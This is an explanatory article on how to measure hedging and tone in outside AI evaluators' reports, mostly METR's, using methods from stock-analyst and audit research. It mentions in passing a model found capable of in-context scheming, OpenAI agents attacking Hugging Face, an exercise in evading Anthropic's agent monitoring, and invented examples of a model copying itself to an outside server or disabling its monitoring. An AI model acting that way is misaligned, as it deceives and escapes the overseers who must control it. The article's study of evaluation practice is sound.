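# Measuring tone, hedging and certainty in AI evaluators' reports over time

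## What evaluator reports are and why their wording is studied

In an evaluator report, an organisation outside an AI company publishes what it found when it tested one of the company's models or checked the company's own account of the risks. Evaluators examine frontier models, the most capable of their time, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and AI agents that act against their developer's intentions. Most readers cannot repeat the tests, so they rely on the evaluator's conclusion and the words that convey how sure the evaluator is. A change from "can" to "may" can therefore alter what a regulator or a journalist takes away, even when the test results stay the same.

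The best-known evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; Apollo Research, which tests, among other things, whether models deceive the people who run them; and METR, a nonprofit. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, and it grew out of the evaluation work of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. METR's dated public list of reports makes its output easy to follow over time, and most of the examples below come from METR.

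### What evaluators publish

The oldest kind of report covers tests of a single model or a small group of models. METR lists 15 of these between March 2023 and September 2026, which is a small sample for a statistical method. It labels 12 of them "Partnership", meaning that the developer took part, and the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, "No company involvement".

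In a second kind of report, the evaluator criticises an argument written by the developer. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." An evaluator can believe that a model is safe and still find the argument for its safety weak, so anyone who scores such a review as favourable or unfavourable has to specify whether the score refers to the model or the argument.

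Some assessments cover a whole company or several companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole for the risk of losing control of AI, then combine the results into public reports on the industry. The first of these was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR has also investigated a single incident, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. In November 2026 it published a long study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

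Sometimes an evaluator's work reaches the public only as a passage in a system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described tests by the Alignment Research Center and noted that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a task) and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR later explained that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, that it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that nobody should regard the work as an audit. Because developers write the passages in system cards, a study of an evaluator's wording has to separate them from text that the evaluator wrote.

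### Why access matters to the wording

After release, outsiders can test a model through its public interface, where they see only what goes into the model and what comes out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review of the conditions for outside evaluation, notes that many rigorous audits need more than this black-box access. Developers decide who gets more access and in what form. The review also reports that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

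*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to a developer's next model, because developers take part voluntarily and access depends on good relations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that close relationships with a developer's staff could have the same effect. This concern is the reason for studying the wording of evaluators' reports. The pressure could arise even without payment. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which they meter use of their models.

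These arguments concern incentives and do not show that any evaluator acted on them. Evaluators also have a reason not to soften their findings, since one that readers catch doing so loses the trust its reports depend on. In November 2026, after eleven weeks with data that only Anthropic could supply, METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That criticism does not fit a simple account of deference, but one harsh sentence cannot show what an evaluator decided to leave out.

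The wording of evaluators' reports has become a more pressing matter since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of these arrangements.

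### Hedges, boosters and tone

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "perhaps" or "we tentatively think". *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) counts hedges in the output of language models. It separates modal words like "might" from first-person doubt like "I believe" or "unclear", because writers use them for somewhat different purposes. A booster strengthens the writer's commitment. Examples are "clearly", "must" and "undoubtedly", which *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) lists as certainty words.

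An invented finding shows the range:

- "The model can clearly copy itself to an outside server without help."
- "The model can copy itself to an outside server without help."
- "We tentatively think the model may be able to copy itself to an outside server without help."

Each version makes the same claim. The first has a booster and the last has three hedges ("tentatively", "think" and "may"). The middle version has neither, but most readers would still take it as confident, because a bare assertion in English commits the writer to the claim. A program that looked only for boosters would miss most of the certainty in a report.

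Tone is how favourable or unfavourable the text is to its subject, and it is separate from certainty. All three versions above are equally unfavourable to the model. In everyday speech, "softer" can mean either a milder judgement or a less certain one. A measurement that doesn't distinguish the two will produce errors, because evaluators express both harsh and mild judgements with varying certainty.

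METR's central estimate in the November 2026 study is alarming but tentative. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but attached "high uncertainty" to the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The sentence saying that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration is unfavourable and nearly firm, qualified only by "overall". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is favourable but qualified, saying that the evidence was "generally clearly represented", though more analysis would have improved it in places. A public comment by Sato, writing for METR about its report on GPT-5, is both favourable and firm. He listed what METR had redacted and said that "none of the redactions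 had any effect on our conclusions or tone".

Certainty also varies within a document. In the same November study, METR wrote that it was "confident" that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) had not caused the acceleration. An average over the whole text would combine that sentence with the tentative one about the doubling.

A hedge can make a report milder towards the model or more worrying, depending on the claim it qualifies. Adding "may" to "the model can disable its monitoring" softens an alarming claim, which is one that a model is dangerous or a developer's work is deficient. Adding it to "the safeguards will hold" weakens a reassuring claim, which is one that the model is safe or the work is adequate. A rise in hedging therefore counts as softening only when it occurs in alarming claims, and an overall count of hedges does not show which claims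 were hedged.

### Three ways to arrive at the same sentence

Suppose an evaluator publishes the sentence "The model may be able to disable its own monitoring." At least three histories could have led to that sentence.

When an evaluator's report says that a model "may" do something, the word can reflect caution, self-censorship or an imposed edit. Caution means the wording is as uncertain as the author believes the evidence to be. For example, the evaluator saw the behavior in two trials out of fifty, in an artificial setting, and does not know whether it would happen in ordinary use. Self-censorship means the author uses wording softer than their belief, or omits a claim, because they expect bad consequences. For example, the evaluator saw the behavior in forty trials out of fifty and has no real doubt, but expects the developer to withhold its next model if the report is blunt. The word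 is an imposed edit if the evaluator wrote "can" and the developer, which had a contractual right to review the text, required "may" before it would agree to publication.

Reading the sentence is not enough to distinguish the three. An investigator also needs the test results, an earlier draft, or a record of who could change the text. Even with that evidence, caution and self-censorship are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because both depend on what the author believed. An evaluator who has worked beside a developer's staff for months may come to judge them more kindly, and do so sincerely. This meets the definition of caution, even though the relationship has biased the evaluator's judgement.

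A real report can combine imposed edits, caution and self-censorship. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages in the autumn of 2026, and according to Mowshowitz's quotations from the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this imposed edit, writing "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing others how to go faster, and said that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team also had doubts and disagreements of its own, which point to caution. Readers know about the redactions and the doubts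 because the parties disclosed them, but self-censorship is seldom disclosed.

Omitting an uncertain finding can also make a report appear more certain. Suppose a report of 1,000 words contains 20 hedges, a rate of 20 per 1,000 words. The most alarming finding takes up 100 of those words and contains 6 of the hedges, because the evidence for it is thin. If the authors decide that the finding isn't worth including, 14 hedges remain in 900 words, and the rate falls to about 15.6. The public now learns less about the danger, but the report counts as more certain. Redacting the same passage has the same effect. Researchers who count hedges therefore also need to record which claims each report makes.

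### The question, and who has studied it

The methods that follow test whether an evaluator's wording shifted after an event that changed its incentives, such as a dispute over access, a new funder or a senior author leaving to join a developer. The cause of any shift is harder to establish. An evaluator might hedge more after a dispute because it became afraid, or because it lost access and so had weaker evidence, in which case the hedges are honest.

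As of November 2026, no published study appears to have counted hedges or scored tone in evaluators' reports over time, though an unpublished or obscure one may exist. Existing work covers related documents.

The closest study is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). He collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, the policies that state when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Of the changes he found, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes by his strict standard, and 30% by a lenient one that gives credit for partial mentions. The study shows that wording changes between versions can be coded systematically, though there is some doubt about the coding itself because language models did the first pass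 and the reliability checks, and no human coded independently of Zhu. But it covers only developers' policies and leaves out system cards. The wording also differs in meaning, since changing "must" to "may" in a policy weakens an obligation, whereas "may" in an evaluator's finding usually marks a weaker belief.

The closest work on language about certainty is *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* by Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026). They ran six invented AI systems through eight online questionnaires that claim to tell companies their duties under European law, and found that the 48 resulting reports often used uncertain or conditional language. Software produced the reports from fixed questions, with only one report for each combination of tool and system, so the study has no evaluator with something to lose and can't show change over time.

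Other researchers have measured what reports cover. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues analysed 186 reports that developers issued at release and 183 later sources. They found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. They also looked at joint reports by the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them from the quantitative data because those reports deal mainly with other risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports against a standard for completeness.

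At least one paper examines single words closely. Samadi's *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* looks at OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "marginally" crossed a threshold for medium risk in persuasion, and asks whether a reader can follow the reasoning from the test result to the risk label. This is the right kind of attention to wording, but it covers only one document from one developer at one point in time. To find studies that link changes in wording to what the writer stood to gain or lose, we have to look at research on stock analysts, auditors and company filings.

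## What studies of analyst, audit and company reports found

Of the writers whose work researchers have studied in bulk, stock analysts are the closest parallel to AI evaluators. A sell-side analyst works for a bank or brokerage firm and writes reports on companies for investors. A typical report contains an earnings forecast, a recommendation such as "buy" or "hold", and several pages explaining them. Like evaluators, analysts learn a good deal from private contact with the organisations they study, whose managers can end that contact if they dislike a report.

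Companies publish their actual earnings some months after analysts forecast them, so a researcher can compare an analyst's wording with the size and direction of her forecast error.

### What tone and hedges reveal in analyst reports

In *Evidence on the Information Content of Text in Analyst Reports* (2014), Huang, Zang and Zheng scored the tone of 363,952 analyst reports with a naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns from hand-labelled sentences which words tend to occur in favourable and unfavourable ones. Share prices moved with the tone of the text even after the researchers allowed for the forecast, recommendation and target price in the same report. Investors reacted more strongly to negative text than to positive text, and they found the text more useful when the analyst wrote assertively. If readers of evaluators' reports behave in the same way, softening a criticism changes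 their reaction more than softening praise does.

It is not obvious why the prose should add anything. An analyst who knows something about next year's earnings could simply put it into her forecast. Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, propose that some knowledge is too vague to turn into a number. An analyst may be convinced that a new chief executive has given a company better focus, for instance, without any idea whether that is worth two cents a share or ten. They split the earnings and the forecast into parts:

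- actual earnings = what the precise information implies + what the vague information adds + surprise
- forecast = what the precise information implies + bias + noise

The forecast error is the forecast minus the actual earnings. The precise part cancels, leaving bias plus noise, minus the vague part and the surprise. Favourable prose should therefore accompany forecasts that turn out too low. Suppose an analyst writes warmly about a company and forecasts earnings of $2.00 a share, but the company earns $2.10. The error is minus $0.10, and the warm prose correctly suggested that earnings would be higher than the forecast. If warm prose merely reflected a mood that also inflated the forecast, it would tend to accompany forecasts that were too high.

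To test this, Xiao and Zang took 635,041 reports on large American companies from 1995 to 2012 and kept the 241,045 that came with a change to a forecast, target price or recommendation. A language model trained on financial text labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral. They measured a report's tone as the number of positive sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of sentences. For example, a report with 20 positive, 10 negative and 18 neutral sentences would score about 0.21. The average score was 0.14.

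Reports with more favourable prose tended to have forecasts that were too low. When tone rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much reports typically differ, the forecast error fell by 6% of its own standard deviation. That effect is too small to see in a single report. But it held when the researchers compared reports by the same analyst on the same company, so it can't be explained by some analysts being habitually cheerful. Tone also predicted whether analysts later raised or lowered their forecasts, target prices and recommendations.

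In the average analyst report, 38% of sentences contained a word from the researchers' hedge list, which includes "may", "probably", "some" and "around". The researchers classed a report as vague if its share of hedged sentences was above that analyst's own median. They also measured vagueness by the share of sentences with no dollar or percent sign. Tone predicted forecast errors two to almost three times as strongly in the vague reports as in the others. Analysts seem to have hedged where they knew something useful that they could not measure. Deleting those hedges would have made the reports sound better informed than they were.

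To check the hedge list, the researchers picked out 6,762 sentences in which analysts said outright that their information was vague, imprecise or hard to value. A listed hedge appeared in 65% of them, well above the average. The list missed the other 35%, even though it was built for this kind of document.

Xiao and Zang assume that analysts have no reason to mislead the large investors they write for. They accept that vague wording could be a tactic where interests conflict, as between politicians and voters or managers and investors, but argue that the predictive power of analysts' prose counts against such tactics in their sample. That predictive power is evidence against analysts using vague language to hide what they know, but it doesn't rule out an analyst softening every criticism by the same amount, because her tone would still vary with what she knew and would still predict her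 errors. Any study that compares an evaluator only with itself has the same limitation, because an evaluator that had softened its reports from the start would show no shift.

In a larger study, *Analysts’ Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, Ke (2024) collected 1,144,952 reports that 115 brokerage firms issued between 1998 and 2023. Ke removed the numerals from each report and used a language model to convert the remaining text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content. A statistical model based on these embeddings predicted between 8% and 30% of the variation in forecast errors in reports not used to build it, depending on how far ahead the analyst was forecasting. The embeddings do not show whether a hedge, a harsh adjective or the mention of a new product produced the prediction, so a researcher who wants to know if hedging changed still has to count hedges.

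Ke also used a language model to separate the facts in each report from the analyst's opinions about the future. When two analysts disagreed about a company's near-term earnings, their reports tended to differ in both facts and opinions. The same method could help distinguish an evaluator that reports fewer facts because it has lost access from one that has the same facts but draws a milder conclusion out of fear.

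Analysts also gave more space to profits in good times, and more to debt and the wider economy in recessions. An AI evaluator's wording could change for an equally innocent reason, such as a new model that poses different risks from the last one.

### What analysts risk by criticising a company

None of these results shows what happens when an honest report hurts its author. *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 365 analysts and interviewed 18. It asked what was likely to happen if an analyst issued a recommendation well below the consensus among analysts who cover the company. Respondents thought the two most likely consequences were more credibility with investors and loss of access to the company's managers. They thought a smaller bonus or a missed promotion was much less likely.

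An analyst who loses access to a company's managers loses both information and revenue. Respondents ranked private communication with managers second only to their own knowledge of the industry as a basis for earnings forecasts, and more than half spoke to the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company at least five times a year. Revenue suffers because investors reward brokerage firms that can arrange meetings with managers. One interviewee said that a company cancelled a planned round of investor meetings immediately after he lowered his recommendation. Another described the task as being "intellectually honest yet not offensive". Several thought that inexperienced analysts were the most exposed because they were less able to produce their own research.

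Only about 11% of the analysts who received the survey answered it, and they described their own motives. Analysts who wanted to appear independent would have played down the pressure, so the answers may understate it. The survey establishes that analysts feel a threat to their access, but it did not measure whether they changed their reports in response.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005) studied recommendations on 6,337 companies between 1994 and 2000 by analysts at 16 large investment banks. They did not measure wording, but a recommendation is a brief expression of tone. Analysts chose from five grades, from "strong buy" to "sell", and used the bottom two only about 3% of the time. Because a "hold" could be harsh by the standards of the period, the researchers subtracted the median recommendation for the same company from each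 analyst's recommendation. An analyst who wrote "buy" when most others wrote "strong buy" therefore counted as cautious. Comparing AI evaluators requires a similar baseline, such as another evaluator's report on the same model.

The pressure in this study came from the analyst's employer. Investment banks earn fees when they help companies issue shares and bonds, and a company may take that business elsewhere if the bank's analyst criticises it. The researchers measured how closely a bank was tied to a company by the proportion of the company's issues it had handled over the previous five years. Analysts were more favourable to companies with close ties to their bank, and also when their bank had a large brokerage business, which earns commissions when clients trade.

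Analysts made more cautious recommendations on companies in which institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, held more of the shares. These investors vote in an annual ranking that affects analysts' pay and careers, and they decide which brokerage firms get their trading commissions. When institutional ownership was one standard deviation lower, the chance that an analyst would be more favourable than the consensus rose by six percentage points, from a base of 24%. So the same analyst may yield to pressure to be favourable about one company but not another, depending on who is reading.

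AI evaluators have readers who would punish a soft report, but those readers have less power over them than investors have over brokerages. A pension fund that is dissatisfied with a brokerage's research can move its commissions to another firm, while a journalist or regulator who loses confidence in an evaluator can stop citing it. Donors to a nonprofit evaluator could have as much influence as a pension fund if they read the reports closely enough to notice a soft one.

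Analysts became more favourable the longer they followed a company. Ljungqvist and colleagues suggest that analysts may grow too close to managers and lose objectivity, or may drop the companies that do badly, so that the favourable reports remain. An evaluator's tone towards developers could warm over the years for either reason. Analysts who changed employers were relatively cautious when they resumed coverage, although the researchers had expected them to adopt the new bank's biases. A staff move therefore need not shift reports towards the new employer's interests.

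Analysts can also be soft by delaying bad news, which a word count would not detect. The researchers identified sudden falls in share prices and measured how long analysts took to change their recommendations. Analysts took 119.5 days on average, and those whose bank had ties to the company differed from the others by only 1.6 days. Lin, McNichols and O'Brien had earlier found that analysts with such ties were slower to downgrade companies that had recently issued shares. The two studies covered different events, which may explain the disagreement. For evaluators, the comparable measure is the time between finding a problem and publishing it, which an outsider can calculate only if the report gives both dates.

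### When the criticism comes before the loss of access, and when it comes after

Dependence may not be the cause of the favourable reports in these studies, because a company might choose a bank whose analyst already likes it. Ljungqvist and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that favourable recommendations did not raise a bank's chances of winning a company's business. This is evidence against that explanation for banks. Nobody has run the equivalent test on AI developers, who could favour evaluators with a mild view of their models.

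Lack of access can also come before criticism. An analyst who never had private conversations with a company's managers has none to lose, so may be among the first to say that something is wrong. Someone who later noticed that the critics lacked access might conclude that the company had punished them. Similarly, if METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models, produced without the companies' involvement, were blunter than its reports on partners' models, the cause could be METR's freedom to criticise, the evidence available to it, or the models themselves.

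Analysts also choose which companies to write about. The 16 banks covered a company in only 5.6% of the cases where they could have, and an analyst with a poor opinion of a company may prefer to say nothing about it. Ljungqvist and colleagues dealt with this partly by repeating their analysis on the five largest companies in each industry, which analysts at big banks can hardly ignore, and found much the same pattern. An AI evaluator can also choose not to report on a developer. If it stopped doing so after a dispute, its remaining reports might show no change in wording.

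### Separating strategic bias from sincere optimism

An analyst who is too favourable about a company may sincerely overrate it or may be protecting a relationship. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar devised a way to tell these apart by comparing an analyst's recommendation and earnings forecast for the same company. An analyst who sincerely overrates the company should be too optimistic in both, while one with strategic motives should be too optimistic only where it serves their interests.

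Company managers want analysts to give a favourable recommendation but a low earnings forecast, which the company can then beat. A strategic analyst would therefore combine a high recommendation with a modest forecast. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that this combination was common and was related to signs of a conflict of interest.

Answers to the survey by Brown and colleagues fit this account. The researchers asked analysts whether they had felt pressure from the managers of their own research departments to change their published figures. For earnings forecasts, 24% reported downward pressure and 17% upward pressure. For recommendations, 15% reported downward pressure and 24% upward pressure. The recommendation study also found no sign that analysts with close banking ties made less accurate forecasts. Where the bank had helped a company issue shares, its analysts' forecasts were more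 accurate than the consensus, perhaps because the relationship helped them understand the business better.

A mismatch in one report proves little. An analyst can sincerely recommend a company whose earnings she expects to be weak next year if she thinks the shares are cheap. The method works because the mismatch occurs across many analysts and is more common when they stand to gain from it.

Applying the method to an evaluator requires two statements by the same people about the same finding, each with different consequences for them. For example, one could be a report that a developer reads before publication, and the other a later public remark by one of the report's authors. If the authors express equal doubt in both, the doubt is probably sincere. If they hedge in the report but are blunt elsewhere, and no new evidence came out in between, self-censorship or an imposed edit becomes more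 likely.

Investigators occasionally have direct evidence of what a writer believed. American rules require analysts' reports to reflect "the truly held opinions of research analysts", according to one rule quoted by Ke. In 2016 a former Deutsche Bank analyst agreed to pay $100,000 to settle a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator. According to the regulator, he had kept a "buy" rating on the retailer Big Lots while telling colleagues privately that he wanted to preserve his relationship with its management. He neither admitted nor denied the findings. The published report alone could not have shown that his public and private views differed, but the regulator had the power to obtain his private messages.

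Ke could not entirely rule out incentives as another explanation for why the text of analysts' reports predicts their errors. The predictions worked equally well for experienced and inexperienced analysts, and for large and small firms. Interviewees in the survey thought inexperienced analysts were more vulnerable to pressure from companies, so this is some evidence that incentives are not the main cause. The evidence is fairly weak, because analysts of every kind want access.

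### Audit opinions and company filings

Auditors seem an even better comparison because the companies they examine also pay them, but auditing standards give them little choice of words in their most important warning. An American auditor who doubts that a company will survive the coming year must write that there is "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue as a going concern. The standards forbid conditional language in that conclusion, so the auditor can't write that there may be substantial doubt if losses continue. A count of hedges in these passages would be close to zero, however much pressure the client had applied.

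Research on pressure on auditors has concentrated on whether they issue a going-concern warning at all. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined financially distressed companies and found no significant link between the fees a company paid its auditor, for auditing or other services, and the auditor's readiness to issue the warning. The result is reassuring about the decision to warn, but it leaves open whether fees affect passages that auditors word more freely.

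Since 2019, auditors of the largest American public companies have had to describe critical audit matters, the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgement. They write these descriptions for the particular company and must show the draft report to its audit committee, a group of its directors. Some AI evaluators' reports are similarly read by the developer before publication, so critical audit matters are a better model for studying hedging than going-concern warnings are. The going-concern rule also suggests a remedy. If evaluators had to state their main conclusion in fixed terms, developers could not negotiate how strongly it was worded.

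Companies write filings about themselves, so these resemble developers' system cards more than evaluators' reports. Studies of filings are still useful for their method, because companies file the same kind of document every year. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared successive American filings from 1995 to 2014 in *Lazy Prices* (2020). Companies that changed their wording substantially later had lower share returns than companies that mostly repeated the previous year's text. Investors did not react when the altered filings appeared, which suggests that few of them had compared the new text with the old.

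That finding gives a reason to compare documents over time, even when no single document looks unusual. It doesn't show that the companies were trying to conceal anything, since a company in trouble has more to explain and its lawyers may insist on new warnings. But *Vague Knowledge*, by Xiao and Zang, cites earlier research in which managers used unverifiable language strategically because outsiders find it hard to check. Analysts' hedges, by contrast, carried real information, so a hedge can mean different things in different kinds of document, depending on who wrote it and what that writer stood to lose.

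### Using these methods without an earnings report

Some of these designs are easy to apply to evaluators' reports. A researcher can compare each report with its evaluator's usual rate of hedging, as Xiao and Zang did with each analyst's median, and with what others said about the same model. But there are so few reports that an effect as small as the one Xiao and Zang found for tone would be undetectable.

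Later outcomes are harder to find for AI evaluations than for analysts' reports. Companies publish quarterly earnings on a schedule, in dollars. When an evaluator writes that a model "may" be able to escape its controls, there is no set date for learning whether it can. Later tests can help, especially if someone gives the same model better tools or more time, and so can incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a researcher could go back to earlier assessments of OpenAI's models and check how firmly they had described that kind of behaviour.

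If nothing bad happens in the year after an alarming report, the evaluator may still have been right, because the developer may have read the report and fixed the problem. An analyst's pessimism seldom changes what a company earns that quarter, whereas evaluators write partly to prevent what they describe. The record can look the same whether a blunt warning worked or was mistaken, so scoring evaluators on whether their warnings came true would penalise some of the most useful evaluators.

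## Assembling the reports and recording who could change them

METR's public list of model evaluation reports marks 12 as "Partnership" and three as "No company involvement". These labels seem to offer a ready-made comparison, since a researcher could count the hedges in each group and attribute any difference to the developer's involvement.

Unfortunately, the two groups also differ in several other ways. METR published the three independent reports, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, between 12 February and 27 June 2025. Of the 12 partnership reports, seven are about OpenAI's models, three about Anthropic's and two about both. So in the listed reports, METR never tested the same developer's models both with and without the developer's help. The developers in the two groups are also from different countries, and only DeepSeek and Qwen publish the weights of the listed models, the numbers that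 make up a trained model.

A researcher can at least remove the difference in date by comparing the three independent reports with the three partnership reports METR published during the same months, one on GPT-4.5, one on Claude 3.7, and one on o3 and o4-mini. But there are only 20 ways to split six reports into two groups of three, so even if every independent report had fewer hedges than every partnership report, that pattern would turn up by chance one time in 20. The company, the country or the openness of the model could also still be the cause.

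METR has tested models that would help to separate these causes, but it wrote little about them. In its November 2025 progress report, METR mentioned evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, and sent readers to an online dashboard that has scores but almost no prose to analyse. None of the four models is on the list. A full report on gpt-oss-120b would have been especially useful, because it is an American model with published weights.

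### Deciding which documents belong

The list of 15 covers only tests of models. METR's *Featured Research* lists seven other documents, all labelled "Partnership". They are the *Frontier Risk Report*, the Hugging Face investigation, three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, and an exercise in which METR tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Two documents from November 2026 are also candidates. One is METR's study of research at Anthropic, and the other is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which draws on tests of public models.

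One workable rule is to include every dated document that an evaluator published under its own name and that reaches a conclusion about a named model or developer. Researchers should choose the rule before they read for tone, because someone who has already noticed a suspiciously mild report can easily find a reason to include it.

Some reports will be missing for reasons that outsiders can't see. In the pilot for the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the published report, and readers can't tell whether any others withdrew. If companies tend to withdraw when an assessment is going badly, the published reports will be milder on average than they would have been if no company had withdrawn.

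METR has published too few reports to support much statistical analysis, so a collector will want reports from other evaluators too. There appears to be no published count of reports from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a minimum for the early years. Its sample of 20 reports on frontier systems, from 2023 to early 2025, includes three from METR, one from Apollo and three from the UK institute, two of them written jointly with the US institute. A complete collection would probably contain dozens of reports rather than hundreds.

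Although there are only two joint reports, they are valuable because they cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and METR published its own report on models with those names in January 2025. If all the evaluators tested the same versions, their reports provide the kind of baseline that Ljungqvist and colleagues used for stock analysts.

Much of what Apollo and the government institutes write reaches the public in developers' system cards. According to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*, Anthropic contracted Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4, and both government institutes tested the model before release. Apollo described the early version as "clearly capable of in-context scheming", meaning it would deceive people to pursue a goal. This alarming description, with "clearly" as a booster, shows that a developer will sometimes print an evaluator's harsh words.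 But an outsider does not know what else Apollo wrote, so even a verbatim quotation belongs with the other system-card passages, apart from the evaluator's own reports.

### What to record about each report

For every document, the researcher needs to know its type, authors and length, what access the evaluator had and for how long, whether anyone paid for the work, who had the right to review the document, and what was redacted. Two existing schemes cover much of this.

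Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card", a standard record of its circumstances. They read 25 papers on AI evaluation, scored how strongly each one recommended reporting various facts, and arrived at six features:

- who the evaluators are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- the integrity of the process, meaning how the evaluator was selected and paid
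- review, meaning independent checks of the methods and ways for readers to get errors corrected

They then scored the 20 reports in their sample from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports scored above zero on integrity, and all three were developers' own documents. All seven reports from METR, Apollo and the government institutes scored zero on integrity. For older reports, a researcher will therefore have to learn about selection and payment from later posts and news coverage, or by asking the evaluator.

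Staufer and colleagues scored only whether a report disclosed something, so a report whose authors said that nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, would get full marks for review. A collector should likewise write "none" where the evaluator said so and "not stated" where it was silent. METR began attaching notes about its independence to some reports in 2025, but an earlier report without a note may have had the same terms.

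*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things usually grouped under "access". Model access runs from black-box through grey-box (seeing some of the model's internal workings) to white-box (seeing all of them and being able to retrain the model). Model information covers what the developer tells the evaluator about training, safeguards and its own test results. The time frame runs from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

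The paper combines model access and information into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Arrangements can fall between these levels. METR could only query GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also supplied its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), a second version that METR calls "railfree", a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR therefore had black-box access with much more than minimal information. Recording the three aspects separately is better than forcing a report into one level.

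Recording access matters because evaluators with poor access have good reason to hedge. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access helps evaluators avoid both missing dangerous abilities and overestimating them. More time also helps, since evaluators can repeat a test that went wrong. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

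Individual authorship can be hard to record. Kinniment and colleagues' page lists 11 contributors, but the suggested citations for METR's Anthropic study and its Claude Opus 5.5 report give only "METR" as the author. To study what happens when a senior author leaves, researchers need to know who wrote what, and for reports credited only to an organization they may have to rely on acknowledgements or ask the evaluator.

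An evaluator's internal rules also belong in the record, with the date of each version. In a post describing its practices as of February 2026, METR quoted a rule that staff should comment on developers only from public information and caveat their remarks accordingly. Under the rule, staff should also avoid blanket statements, such as that no lab is close to being able to do some task, except in official communication. This complicates comparisons between a report and its authors' remarks elsewhere. A METR researcher who sounds guarded on a forum may be following the rule, so the absence of blunter remarks there is weak evidence that the report was candid.

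### Who had the power to change the text

The collector has to add a field for a developer's power over an evaluator's wording, because neither the audit card's "review" feature nor the access levels describe it. The "Partnership" label can't replace this field, because METR has used it for arrangements with very different terms.

| METR publication | Developer's power over the text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies |
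| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Companies could redact their non-public information but had no right to approve the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final text |
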